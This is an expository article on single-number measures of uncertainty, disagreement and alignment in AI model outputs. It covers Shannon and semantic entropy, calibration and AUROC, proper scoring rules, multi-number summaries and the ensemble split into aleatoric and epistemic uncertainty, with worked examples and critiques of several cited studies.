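# Single-number measures of uncertainty, disagreement and alignment in AI model outputs

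## From a model's outputs to a single score

Given an input, an AI model that labels images or answers questions assigns a probability to each possible label, or to each piece of text that could come next. A selection rule then uses these probabilities to choose an output. The full set of probabilities is the model's *output distribution*. Distributions with many entries are awkward to rank, compare or print, so researchers usually compress each one into a *score*, a single number such as an entropy, a rate of disagreement or a similarity to public opinion.

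A developer may use a single-number score to decide when a chatbot should decline to answer, or when a small, cheap model should pass a question to a larger one. Social scientists use other scores to judge whether a model can stand in for survey respondents, and safety evaluators report how often a model misbehaves. Most of these scores are calculated with a few formulas, several of which are versions of the entropy that Claude Shannon defined in 1948.

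### Distributions over labels, tokens and answers

A classifier assigns a probability to each label in a fixed list. For one photograph, it might give 0.7 to "cat", 0.2 to "dog" and 0.1 to "fox". The labels are mutually exclusive, and the probabilities sum to one.

A language model works with *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, a program draws one, and the model repeats the calculation with that token added to the text. Its output distribution therefore covers only the next token, which may be a small part of an answer. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) points to two complications: answers vary in length, and many wordings express the same meaning. A token probability therefore mixes uncertainty about phrasing with uncertainty about content.

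The distribution over whole answers takes more work to obtain. The probability of one exact wording is the product of its token probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. If the model writes out reasoning first, the probability of an answer is an average over all the reasoning it might have written. Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, define it this way. For a question q, an answer a and a reasoning text r, before the model has written anything:

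p(a | q) = Σᵣ p(r | q) · p(a | q, r)

Nobody can list every possible r, so researchers estimate the sum by sampling. They ask the model the same question many times, reduce each reply to its final answer, and count how often each answer appears. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) distinguishes this average from the probability that the same model gives an answer without reasoning. A model can thus have two different answer distributions for the same question, depending on whether it reasons first.

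The option letter with the highest first-token probability can often differ from the option that the model's written reply chooses. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared the two by giving six models multiple-choice questions. On 414 opinion questions, they differed in 66.2% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and in 13.3% for the largest. Some replies opened with "Sure", and many declined to answer, so the first token was often not an answer. On a knowledge test, the smallest Llama 2 model's accuracy was 41.0% by its written replies and 34.9% by its first tokens.

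Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *D-Models and E-Models*, found a different kind of gap, between a model's probabilities at a single step and the frequencies in its full output. They gave models a nearly flat target distribution over the numbers 1 to 9, with no number above 0.2, and asked for a list of several hundred draws from it. In one group of models, which included Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, the top token at each step held more than 0.9 of the probability on average. Yet the finished lists came close to the target frequencies, because the top number changed from step to step. An uncertainty score for these models would therefore be low if computed from a single step but high if computed from the counts over the whole list.

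Researchers can also ask the model to write down a distribution ("A 40%, B 35%…"). *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) compared such stated percentages with next-token probabilities while three models imitated the people of particular countries. The most likely answer differed between the two on 37% of the questions in the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey.

Limits on computation and model access often determine which distribution a study uses. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) needed probabilities for 300 airports. Token probabilities would have taken 300 to 900 runs of the model for each distribution, and most commercial interfaces reveal only the few likeliest tokens. Asking repeatedly for one destination would have taken thousands of calls, and the answers were concentrated on very few airports. When asked once to state a distribution,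 the model named 34 or 35 airports.

### The basic scores on one example

Mudgal (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, gives an example that can be computed by hand. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, was given a four-option question from HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion. The correct option was B. Five sampled replies were D, A, B, D and C, so the estimated answer distribution is 0.4 for D and 0.2 for each of the other options.

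The simplest score is the *highest probability* in the distribution, here 0.4. It ignores how the remaining 0.6 is divided. *Shannon entropy* takes in the whole distribution:

H = −Σₐ p(a) · log₂ p(a)

The term −log₂ p(a) is the surprise of outcome a. It is zero if the outcome is certain, one bit if the outcome has an even chance, and larger for rarer outcomes. Entropy is the average surprise. In the example, D contributes 0.4 × 1.32 = 0.53 bits and the other three letters contribute 0.2 × 2.32 = 0.46 bits each, for a total of 1.92 bits. Some authors use natural logarithms and report entropy in *nats*; one nat is about 1.44 bits.

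An entropy score in bits should be reported with its maximum possible value. Mudgal gives the range for five samples as 0 to 2.32 bits, where the upper end is log₂ 5 and requires all five answers to differ. Five answers to a four-option question cannot all differ, however. The most even split is 2-1-1-1, so the maximum for this question is 1.92 bits. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) divides entropy by the logarithm of the number of samples to make values comparable. On that scale the 2-1-1-1 split scores 0.83, which suggests that the answers could have been more evenly spread when they could not.

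Other scores use the token probabilities of one written reply. The probability of the full sequence shrinks with every token: if each token has probability 0.9, a five-token answer has probability 0.59 and a twenty-token answer 0.12, although the model was equally sure at every step. The usual remedy is the *average token log-probability*:

(1/T) · Σₜ log p(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁, x)

where x is the question, yₜ the token at position t and T the number of tokens. Both answers then score −0.105 in natural logarithms. The averaging has a cost, since it assumes that long answers are no more uncertain than short ones. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use it and concede that it has little theoretical justification. *Perplexity* is the exponential of the negative of this average. *Mean token entropy* applies Shannon's formula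 to the full next-token distribution at each position and averages the results.

*Disagreement* scores can be calculated without probabilities. One version is the share of samples that differ from the most common answer, and another is the share of pairs of samples that differ. For example, if two of five samples are D and the other three differ from D and from each other, the first score is 3/5. The second is 9/10, because only one of the ten pairs matches.

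| Score | Computed from | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | the single reply "D" | 0.000 bits |
| Highest probability | five sampled answers | 0.4 |
| Entropy over answers | five sampled answers | 1.92 bits |
| Entropy divided by log₂ 5 | five sampled answers | 0.83 |
| Share differing from the most common answer | five sampled answers | 0.6 |
| Share of pairs that differ | five sampled answers | 0.9 |

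The top row is inconsistent with all the others. For the entropy to round to 0.000 bits, the top token must have a probability of at least about 0.99997. Five independent draws from such a distribution would include three letters other than D less than once in a billion attempts. The token entropy and the five samples therefore cannot describe the same distribution, and Mudgal does not explain what changed between them.

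Gaps like this usually arise from the text that precedes the answer. Suppose a model first writes a line of reasoning that fully determines its answer letter, with a 40% chance that the reasoning leads to D and a 20% chance for each of the other three letters. The token entropy at the letter is zero in every sample, but the entropy over answers is 1.92 bits. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, call this effect *implicit answer conditioning* and trace it in models that take both images and text. In one of their cases, the right measurement was 2 inches, but the probability of the wrong answer, 3 inches, rose sharply as the model's reasoning converged on it. Averaging the log-probabilities of several samples does not fix the problem, because each sample can look certain even when their answers conflict.

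That account fits Mudgal's case poorly, because he says the small models' replies are only a few tokens long and contain no reasoning. His arithmetic on the five letters is sound, but the example is weaker evidence about why small models look certain.

### Semantic entropy

Free-text answers are harder to count than option letters because a program that compares strings treats "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced *semantic entropy* to deal with this. The procedure has three steps.

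1. Sample several answers to the same question. Farquhar and colleagues later used ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, that is, if each would have to be true were the other true. A second model judges entailment and sees the question along with each answer, because "Paris" alone asserts nothing. Each new answer joins the first group it matches or starts its own.
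3. Add up the probabilities within each group and compute Shannon entropy over the groups.

Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the effect of grouping answers by meaning with three answers to a question about the capital of France. If "Paris" has probability 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, the entropy over wordings is 0.94 nats. Grouping the two Paris answers gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.33 nats. If the second answer were "Rome", all three answers would differ in meaning and the entropy would stay at 0.94 nats.

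Many companies do not reveal the probabilities that the third step needs. Farquhar and colleagues therefore offer a frequency-only version, in which a group's probability is its share of the samples. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) calls this version *cluster-assignment entropy*, but many authors call both versions semantic entropy. Mudgal's 1.92 bits is a frequency-only score. The two versions converge as the number of samples grows, but they can differ noticeably before that. If the three Paris answers each turned up once, the frequency-only version would give the groups probabilities of two thirds and one third and return 0.64 nats instead of 0.33.

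The second step also involves a judgement that isn't visible in the final number. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generated answers by hand, and their entailment model matched those labels in 92.7% of cases in one dataset and 95.5% in another. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) used a harder test, comparing whole groupings with a human rater's. Entailment methods scored between 0.61 and 0.89 on indices where 1 is a perfect match. Whether two answers belong together can also depend on the question. In Farquhar and colleagues' study, a model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes replied "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The grouping step separated the two, so the score flagged the model even though it had been right every time. Separating them would have been correct if the question had asked for the exact day.

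### Uncertainty, disagreement and alignment

The same formula can measure largely unrelated things. If D, A, B, D and C are five samples from one model, 1.92 bits describes that model's *uncertainty* about its answer. If they are single answers from five different models, the entropy is still 1.92 bits, but it measures *disagreement* within an *ensemble*, a set of models that receive the same input. Each of those models might repeat its own letter every time it is asked. If five human annotators chose the letters, the figure measures *human label variation*, which may reflect a vague question or a real difference of view as well as mistakes. A reader cannot tell from the number alone which of these sources produced it.

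*Alignment* has two meanings in this literature. In survey research, it means how closely a model's answers match those of a group of people. An opinion alignment score, such as the one Liu and colleagues use, runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the model's answer distribution matches the group's on every question. In AI safety, alignment means that a system behaves as its developers intend and does not cause harm. The usual score is a *misalignment rate*, the share of responses that a grader, often another model, judges harmful or contrary to what the developers intended.

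A model can follow its developer's intention and still match a population's views poorly, or the reverse. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the smallest Llama 2 chat model declined to answer as many as 51.4% of the opinion questions. They attribute such refusals to training that discourages models from taking sides on sensitive issues. The refusals follow the developer's intention, but they leave the model unlike any surveyed public. Conversely, a model that exactly reproduced a population's views would also reproduce its prejudices.

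### Calibration and ranking

To find out whether a score tracks correctness, researchers compare it with graded answers, and they ask two separate questions of it.

A model's *confidence* is the probability that it assigns to, or states for, its own answer being right. A researcher can estimate confidence from the samples (D has a share of 0.4), or ask the model whether its answer is correct and take the probability of "yes". Confidence is *calibrated* if it matches how often the answers are right, so that, for example, answers with confidence 0.4 are right 40% of the time. The standard summary is *expected calibration error*, which *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) describes as the discrepancy between predicted uncertainty and actual error rates. If 40 of 100 answers at confidence 0.4 are right, and 70 of 100 answers at confidence 0.9 are right, the gaps between confidence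 and accuracy are 0 and 0.2. The expected calibration error is their average, 0.1.

Calibration does not apply directly to an entropy such as 1.92 bits, because it is not a probability of being right. *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, depends only on how a score ranks answers. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose three right answers have entropies of 0, 0 and 0.97 bits, and two wrong ones have 1.92 and 0.72. The wrong answer has the higher entropy in five of the six wrong-right pairs, so AUROC is 0.83. Doubling every entropy would not change AUROC. If the model had instead repeated the second wrong answer in all five samples, that answer's entropy would be 0 and AUROC would drop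 to 0.67.

A model can be well calibrated and still rank its answers poorly. In the calibration example, 110 of the 200 answers were right, so a model that gave every answer a confidence of 0.55 would have a calibration error of zero. Its AUROC would be only 0.5, because identical confidences can't separate right answers from wrong ones. The original confidences have a higher calibration error, 0.1, but a better AUROC, 0.65.

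An AUROC also applies only to the target it was computed for. Pishehvar and colleagues distinguish "the small model is wrong" from "the small model is wrong and the large one is right". A question that both models get wrong is a positive case for the first target and a negative one for the second. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) planted errors in the earlier steps of arithmetic problems and trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activations. The classifier detected the planted errors with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five model variants, but did little better than chance at predicting which of those errors would lead to a wrong final answer.

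All of this assumes that nobody has optimised the model to improve its score. *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that a measure tends to stop tracking what it was meant to measure once people use it as a target.

### Exact description, poor measurement

A score can describe a distribution exactly and still be a poor measure of error, ignorance or human disagreement. This is clearest for error. In Mudgal's tests, Gemma3-1B, a small model from Google, often gave the same wrong answer in sample after sample. In those cases its semantic entropy was correctly close to zero, because the answers agreed. Farquhar and colleagues accordingly restrict their claims to errors that vary from one sample to the next.

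A model's ignorance is hard to detect from entropy alone. A model with good evidence that a coin is fair should give heads and tails a probability of 0.5 each, and a model with no information about the coin might do the same. Both distributions have an entropy of one bit, but the first model's uncertainty is *aleatoric* (it comes from the randomness of the coin) and the second's is *epistemic* (it comes from the model's lack of information).

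Liu and colleagues found that people's answers to the World Values Survey had an average entropy of 0.766. The next-token distributions of the models they tested were far more concentrated, with entropies between 0.17 and 0.51, while the models' stated distributions were somewhat flatter than the human ones, with entropies between 0.83 and 0.87. A researcher who used next-token entropy to estimate how divided the public is would have found near-consensus on questions that divide people.

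## What any single score must leave out

Scores fall short of what people want them to measure partly because one number cannot fully describe a distribution over three or more outcomes. Every score therefore discards some information, and different scores discard different information.

### Counting dimensions

A distribution over K outcomes has K probabilities, but only K − 1 of them can vary freely because they sum to one. With two outcomes, one probability fixes the other. With three, two can vary, and the possible distributions fill a triangle in which each corner gives one outcome a probability of one.

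No continuous score can give every point of that triangle its own value. If two points on a closed loop in the triangle have different scores, two separate stretches of the loop connect them. Because the score changes without jumps, it passes through every intermediate value on each stretch, so distributions on opposite stretches must share scores. If no two points on the loop have different scores, they all share one. A score that jumps can give every point its own value, for instance by interleaving the decimal digits of two probabilities to store both in a single number. But a tiny change in one probability could then change the score a lot, which makes it useless for comparing how uncertain two cases are.

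The distributions (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.45, 0.45, 0.10) both have an entropy of 1.37 bits, although the first has a clear favourite and the second has a tie for first place.

Even when there are only two outcomes, entropy does not show which one is more likely. A model that is 90% sure of "yes" and a model that is 90% sure of "no" both have an entropy of 0.47 bits. On an opinion question, a model that strongly favours a policy could have the same entropy as a public that strongly opposes it. This is by design. *Statistical Uncertainty and Information*, a university lecture note, lists five properties that any measure of uncertainty must have, including that swapping the probabilities leaves the measure unchanged.

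### Two scores that disagree

Consider two questions with three possible answers each. For one, a model's answer distribution is p = (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). For the other, it is q = (0.5, 0.45, 0.05). Their entropies are:

H(p) = 0.6 × 0.737 + 0.2 × 2.322 + 0.2 × 2.322 = 1.37 bits

H(q) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.45 × 1.152 + 0.05 × 4.322 = 1.23 bits

By entropy, p is more uncertain than q. By one minus the highest probability, q is more uncertain, scoring 0.5 to p's 0.4. A developer who can send only one of the two questions to a human expert would therefore choose a different question depending on the score, even though both calculations are correct and use the same probabilities.

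The reversal occurs because the third answer in q has a probability near zero, which lowers the entropy but does not affect one minus the highest probability.

### Majorization

The usual scores all agree on many other pairs of distributions, and *majorization* is the rule that identifies those pairs. It compares running totals of each distribution's probabilities, added from largest to smallest. One distribution majorizes another if its running total is at least as large at every step, which means it is at least as concentrated.

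| Distribution | Largest probability | Two largest | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), or p | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.45, 0.05), or q | 0.5 | 0.95 | 1 |

The middle row is p with 0.1 moved from the most likely answer to a less likely one. Evening out a distribution in this way never raises a running total, so p majorizes the result. All the usual scores are *Schur-concave*, meaning that they rise or stay the same under such a change. Here entropy rises from 1.37 to 1.49 bits, and one minus the highest probability rises from 0.4 to 0.5.

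Neither p nor q majorizes the other, because p has the larger total at the first step and q has the larger total at the second. Turning p into q requires moving 0.1 away from the favourite, which spreads the distribution out, and then moving 0.15 from the third answer to the second, which concentrates it. Each score weights these two changes differently.

Majorization is only a *partial order*, so it leaves some pairs of distributions unranked. For any unranked pair, there are two Schur-concave scores that disagree about the order. With only two outcomes, every pair is ranked, because the distribution whose largest probability is higher majorizes the other. The usual scores can therefore give conflicting rankings only when there are at least three outcomes.

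### Proper scoring rules

The conflict is easier to understand if one reads each score as a cost. Suppose a forecaster states a distribution s, an outcome y then occurs, and a rule charges the forecaster a loss ℓ(s, y). If the true probabilities are p, the forecaster's expected loss is:

L(s, p) = Σ_y p(y) · ℓ(s, y)

A scoring rule is *proper* if a forecaster who believes p gets the lowest possible expected loss by stating p. It is *strictly proper* if every other statement gives a higher expected loss. Such rules encourage honest forecasts, which is why some developers use them as training rewards.

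The *Brier loss* is one strictly proper loss. It adds up the squared differences between each label's stated probability and its outcome, which is 1 for the label that occurred and 0 for the others. If the true probabilities are p = (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), an honest forecaster loses 0.24 when the first label occurs and 1.04 otherwise, for an expected loss of 0.56. A forecaster who exaggerates by stating (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) loses only 0.06 when the first label occurs but 1.46 otherwise, which raises the expected loss to 0.62.

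An honest forecaster who knows p still expects to lose 0.56 because the outcome is unpredictable. This remaining loss measures uncertainty. In *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, Grünwald and Dawid (2004) call it the generalized entropy of the loss function, and their examples include the three most common cases.

| Rule | Loss if y occurs | Lowest expected loss | Value for p | Value for q |
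|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | −log₂ s(y) | Shannon entropy | 1.37 | 1.23 |
| Brier loss | squared differences, summed | Gini impurity, 1 − Σ p(k)² | 0.56 | 0.545 |
| Zero-one loss | 0 if y is the label with the highest stated probability, 1 otherwise | 1 − highest probability | 0.4 | 0.5 |

*Gini impurity* is also the probability that two independent draws from the distribution differ, so the share of sampled pairs that disagree approaches it as the number of samples grows. The zero-one loss is proper but not strictly proper. The exaggerated forecast above receives the same loss as the honest one because both give the same outcome the highest probability.

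The correspondence also works in reverse. A function is *concave* if mixing two distributions gives a score at least as high as the average of their two scores. *Uncertainty functionals revisited* (Bect and Zhu, 2026) proves that, with finitely many outcomes, every non-negative concave function is the lowest expected loss of some proper scoring rule. Grünwald and Dawid show how to build the rule from the flat surface that touches the function at the stated distribution s. The loss for each outcome is the surface's height at the point where that outcome has probability 1. For example, with two outcomes and a stated probability of 0.9, the tangent to Gini impurity has heights of 0.02 and 1.62 at the two ends, which are the Brier losses for being right and wrong.

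### Information that does not change the decision

New evidence can make someone less certain, but a sensible measure of uncertainty should not rise on average when new evidence arrives. Bect and Zhu credit the statistician Morris DeGroot with proving that, for finitely many outcomes, the functions with this property are exactly the concave ones.

How much a test reduces uncertainty depends on the score used to measure it. Suppose a patient has a 0.9 chance of having a certain illness, and a test has a 0.75 chance of raising that probability to 1 and a 0.25 chance of lowering it to 0.6. The test reduces average entropy from 0.47 to 0.24 bits and average Gini impurity from 0.18 to 0.12, but one minus the highest probability stays at 0.1 on average. By that last score the test is worthless, which is correct for someone who only wants to name the likelier diagnosis, because the illness remains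 the best guess whatever the result.

The theorem fails for some infinite sets of outcomes. Bect and Zhu give the example of a quantity that could be any real number. Their score adds up v(1 − v) over all individual numbers, where v is each number's probability. Under a smooth bell-like distribution centred on zero, each number has probability zero, so the score is zero. Learning the quantity's size but not its sign leaves two equally likely values and raises the score to 0.5. The information increases the measured uncertainty every time, even though the score is a concave function. The theorem does hold for Shannon entropy and Gini impurity on any countable set, such as the set of all finite texts a language model could write.

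### A score for a decision

DeGroot (1962) wrote in *Uncertainty, Information, and Sequential Experiments* that the choice of an uncertainty function would typically depend on how the experimenter means to use the knowledge. If the possible actions and their losses are known, the function would presumably follow from the losses. On this view, it makes little sense to ask which of two probability distributions is more uncertain without saying how the answer will be used.

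The right score for a real decision depends on the losses involved and may be very different from entropy. Suppose that eating a poisonous mushroom carries a loss of 100, throwing away a safe one carries a loss of 1, and the correct action carries none. If r is the probability that the mushroom is poisonous, the lowest expected loss is the smaller of 100r and 1 − r. This is 0.9 at r = 0.1 but 0.1 at r = 0.9. Entropy is the same at both values, as is any other symmetric score, so such scores cannot reproduce the difference even with only two outcomes. The expected loss is highest when r is about 0.01, so for this decision the most uncertain state is one in which the mushroom is about 99% likely to be safe.

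This is also where a single number works best. If the decision and its losses are fixed and the probabilities are right, the matching score contains everything needed to decide whether to act on the model's best answer. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and asking a human expert has a loss of 0.45. The expected loss from answering is 0.4 for p and 0.5 for q, so the system should answer the first question and refer the second. Knowing the rest of either distribution would not change either decision. An entropy threshold cannot produce both decisions, because any threshold that refers the second question also refers the first.

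Both conditions are hard to meet. The costs have to be known in advance and be the same for everyone who uses the score, which is rarely true of a published figure. If the model is overconfident, expected losses calculated from its probabilities will also be too low, whichever formula is used.

### Experiments on matching the score to the task

In *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules*, Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) tested this idea on classifiers for images and tabular data. They built uncertainty scores from log, Brier and zero-one loss and compared them on three tasks. Their classifiers produced several distributions for each input. From these they computed a *total* score, which is the generalized entropy of the averaged prediction, and an *epistemic* score, which is the expected reduction in loss from knowing which distribution was correct.

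In *selective prediction*, a system declines the cases it finds most uncertain and answers the rest. Hofman and colleagues measured the average loss on the answered cases as the share of declined cases varied. They proved that it is best to keep cases in order of expected loss, lowest first. This follows almost directly from the definitions, but it is useful because it implies that the total score should come from the same loss used to evaluate the answers. In their test, a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) classified types of forest cover. The matching score worked best for each of the three losses, most clearly for zero-one loss, the usual one for this task.

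They add that matching may make little difference on standard image benchmarks such as CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes. Uncertainty on these benchmarks is often between only a few classes, and when it is between two, the three total scores rank cases identically.

*Out-of-distribution detection* means recognising inputs unlike the training data. Hofman and colleagues tested this by training a network on CIFAR-10 and mixing in images from three other collections. They used the epistemic scores and obtained the multiple distributions in three ways for each collection, which gave nine comparisons. They measured detection by AUROC, which here is the chance that an unfamiliar image has a higher score than a familiar one. The log-loss score had the highest AUROC in all nine comparisons, from 0.829 to 0.872. The Brier score's AUROC was lower by 0.004 to 0.013, and the zero-one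 score's by 0.037 to 0.134.

The ranking was different in *active learning*, in which a system chooses the examples that people should label next. For handwritten digits, the researchers started with 100 labelled images and let the classifier request 100 more in each of 50 rounds. The epistemic score from zero-one loss gave the lowest error rates on this and the other datasets in their main comparison. Their explanation is that this score directs labelling to images whose most probable label is in doubt. If one plausible distribution is (0.9, 0.1) and another is (0.6, 0.4), both give the same label the higher probability, so the zero-one score is zero, but the log and Brier scores still register epistemic uncertainty.

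These results support DeGroot's position, since no score did best on every task. They are less useful for choosing a score, because the proof covers only selective prediction and the paper does not explain why particular losses do better on the other two tasks. None of the experiments used language models, whose possible answers are far more numerous and harder to list.

### Summaries with more than one number

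When several people will use an output for different decisions, a natural response is to report more of the distribution. A system can list its likely answers, describe its uncertainty in words, or report a family of scores.

Ecologists have a well-developed example in *Hill numbers*, named after Mark Hill. Their outcomes are species, and the probabilities are each species' share of a community. The Hill number of order a is:

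D(a) = (Σ p(k)^a)^(1/(1−a))

The result is an effective number of species. If n species are equally common, it is n at every order. Order 0 counts every species present, however rare, and higher orders give more weight to common species. Order 1, defined as a limit, is the exponential of Shannon entropy in nats. Order 2 is 1/Σ p(k)². At infinite order, the result depends only on the most common species.

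| Order | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D for p = (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 3 | 2.59 | 2.27 | 2.08 | 1.67 |
| D for q = (0.5, 0.45, 0.05) | 3 | 2.35 | 2.20 | 2.15 | 2.00 |

The two rows cross at an order of about 2.5, so p is more spread out if rare answers matter, but q is more spread out if only the most common answers do. For K outcomes, the Hill numbers of orders 2 to K are enough to recover all the probabilities, which matches the K − 1 free dimensions. They don't show which answer each probability belongs to, so 90% "yes" and 90% "no" have the same Hill numbers.

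A score can partly reflect what the outcomes are if it includes the distance between them. Bect and Zhu describe a family of such scores, which the statistician C. R. Rao called *quadratic entropy*. Each score is the average distance between two independent draws. If every pair of different outcomes is at distance 1, it reduces to Gini impurity. If a model is split evenly between the years 1998 and 1999, or between 1998 and 1850, the entropy is one bit either way, but the average distance is 0.5 years in the first case and 74 in the second. The distances have to meet a mathematical condition called *conditional negative definiteness*, or new evidence could raise the score on average.

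Another option is to report both entropy, the average surprise, and *varentropy*, the variance of surprise. The two distributions that share an entropy of 1.37 bits have different varentropies, 0.60 for (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and 0.42 for (0.45, 0.45, 0.10).

Ahmed, Ong and DeLuca (2026), in *LogitScope*, present software that computes both quantities for each token a language model processes. They interpret high entropy with high varentropy as a sign that the model is split between distinct options. That reading is unreliable, because an even split between two tokens has zero varentropy, since both are equally surprising. In the pair above, the tied distribution also has the lower varentropy. High varentropy can instead come from one likely token plus a long tail of rare ones. If one token has probability 0.5 and a thousand others share the rest equally, varentropy is about 25 bits squared.

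To demonstrate the software, Ahmed and colleagues ran a small model on the preamble to the US Declaration of Independence and then on the same words in reverse. Mean entropy rose from 1.70 to 6.33 and mean varentropy from 3.46 to 8.63. Since both scores rose together, the test doesn't show that varentropy adds anything beyond entropy. Ahmed and colleagues also warn that careful prompting can lower entropy without making answers more correct.

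### Axioms and what they assume

One way to look for a single best score is to list the properties that any measure of uncertainty should have. *Statistical Uncertainty and Information* presents Shannon entropy as the result of such a list. Its list requires the measure to be symmetric, depend on the probabilities of all the outcomes, be highest when those probabilities are equal, be zero when one outcome is certain, and add up over independent experiments.

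The negative logarithm of the highest probability shares these five properties with Shannon entropy but ranks p and q in the opposite order, giving 0.74 bits for p and 1 bit for q. *Adaptive Decision Making via Entropy Minimization* (2018) adds the condition that the measure be a sum in which the same smooth, concave function applies to each probability. Only Shannon entropy, up to a choice of units, satisfies both this condition and additivity.

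Whether additivity is desirable also depends on the use. It suits message lengths, which add up. One minus the highest probability is not additive. If p and q describe two independent questions, with highest probabilities 0.6 and 0.5, their separate scores sum to 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, while the score for the pair of answers is 1 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. But 0.7 is the correct chance that at least one of the two best guesses is wrong.

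In *Shapley Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) propose axioms specifically for sets of sampled answers. Replacing any answer with a duplicate of the least uncertain one should not raise the score, and replacing any answer with one unrelated to all the others should not lower the score. If a new answer contributes more uncertainty than an old one in every possible combination of answers, substituting it should raise the score.

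The motivating example is the question of who wrote the "Queen of the Night" aria. A model gives a total probability of 0.9 to Mozart, under two wordings, and 0.1 to a wrong name. Semantic entropy is 0.33 nats whatever the wrong name is. The Shapley score is 0.40 if the wrong name is Beethoven and 0.51 if it is Leonardo da Vinci, who was not a composer. The Shapley score therefore builds in a judgement that near misses matter less. Someone who needs the composer's name, and for whom any wrong name is equally bad, has no reason to accept that judgement.

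The method also makes stronger assumptions. An entailment model estimates how strongly each answer implies each of the others, and a formula converts these estimates into correlations. The method then treats the answers as jointly Gaussian variables with those correlations, computes their joint entropy, and divides it among the answers using *Shapley values*, a game-theory technique for sharing out a total.

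Zhu and colleagues state that their score satisfies the duplicate and unrelated-answer axioms and that joint entropy violates them. These claims contradict each other, because their score equals the joint entropy. They define the score as the sum of the answers' Shapley values, which always add up to the total being shared, in this case the joint entropy. With two answers, for instance, the contributions are ½h(1) + ½[h(1,2) − h(2)] and ½h(2) + ½[h(1,2) − h(1)], where h is the entropy, and their sum is h(1,2).

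The other problem is that the default settings restrict the correlation between two separate answers to between 0.30 and 0.50. The duplicate axiom applies to answers with a correlation of 1 and the unrelated-answer axiom to answers with a correlation of 0, so neither case can occur. In tests with three models on two datasets, the score still had an average AUROC of 0.755 for detecting wrong answers, against 0.582 for semantic entropy. These results are evidence that the score is useful for detecting wrong answers, but they don't support the axioms.

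## Splitting uncertainty into two numbers

Entropy alone cannot distinguish a coin known to be fair from one whose bias is completely unknown. Researchers usually address this by reporting aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately. This requires more than one output distribution, so they query an ensemble and compare its members' predictions. If every member gives heads a probability of 0.5, they attribute the uncertainty to the coin (aleatoric). If half the members give heads a probability near 1 and the rest give it one near 0, they attribute much of the uncertainty to a lack of knowledge about the coin (epistemic).

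Splitting uncertainty is appealing in practice because high epistemic uncertainty suggests that more labelled examples would help, while high aleatoric uncertainty suggests that they would not. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* describes one entropy formula as the standard way to make the split in active learning, selective prediction and out-of-distribution detection.

Critics have challenged the formula for epistemic uncertainty, the definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove, and the assumption that the two parts add up to the total. A criticism of one often doesn't affect the others.

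### The entropy decomposition

Let pₘ be the output distribution of member m, and p̄ the average of the M members' distributions. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the average, H(p̄). Since p̄(y) is the mean of the pₘ(y), this entropy equals:

H(p̄) = −(1/M) · Σₘ Σ_y pₘ(y) · log₂ p̄(y)

Subtracting the average entropy of the members, (1/M) · Σₘ H(pₘ), leaves:

I = (1/M) · Σₘ Σ_y pₘ(y) · log₂ [pₘ(y) / p̄(y)]

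This quantity is the *mutual information* between the answer and the choice of member. Suppose someone picks a member at random and draws an answer from its distribution. Mutual information is the average drop in the answer's entropy from learning which member it was. It cannot be negative, because entropy is concave, and it is zero only if all members give the same distribution. So:

total entropy = average member entropy + mutual information

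Average member entropy is usually interpreted as aleatoric uncertainty. If we knew that a particular member was right, we would know the probabilities, and the only uncertainty left would be that member's entropy. Mutual information is then interpreted as epistemic uncertainty.

| Ensemble of two members | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided: (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 1 bit | 0.47 | 0.53 |
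| Unanimous: (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 1 bit | 1 | 0 |

Both ensembles average to (0.5, 0.5), so they have the same total uncertainty. Each member of the divided ensemble contributes 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 bits to the mutual information. Splitting the total therefore shows a difference between the ensembles that the total alone does not.

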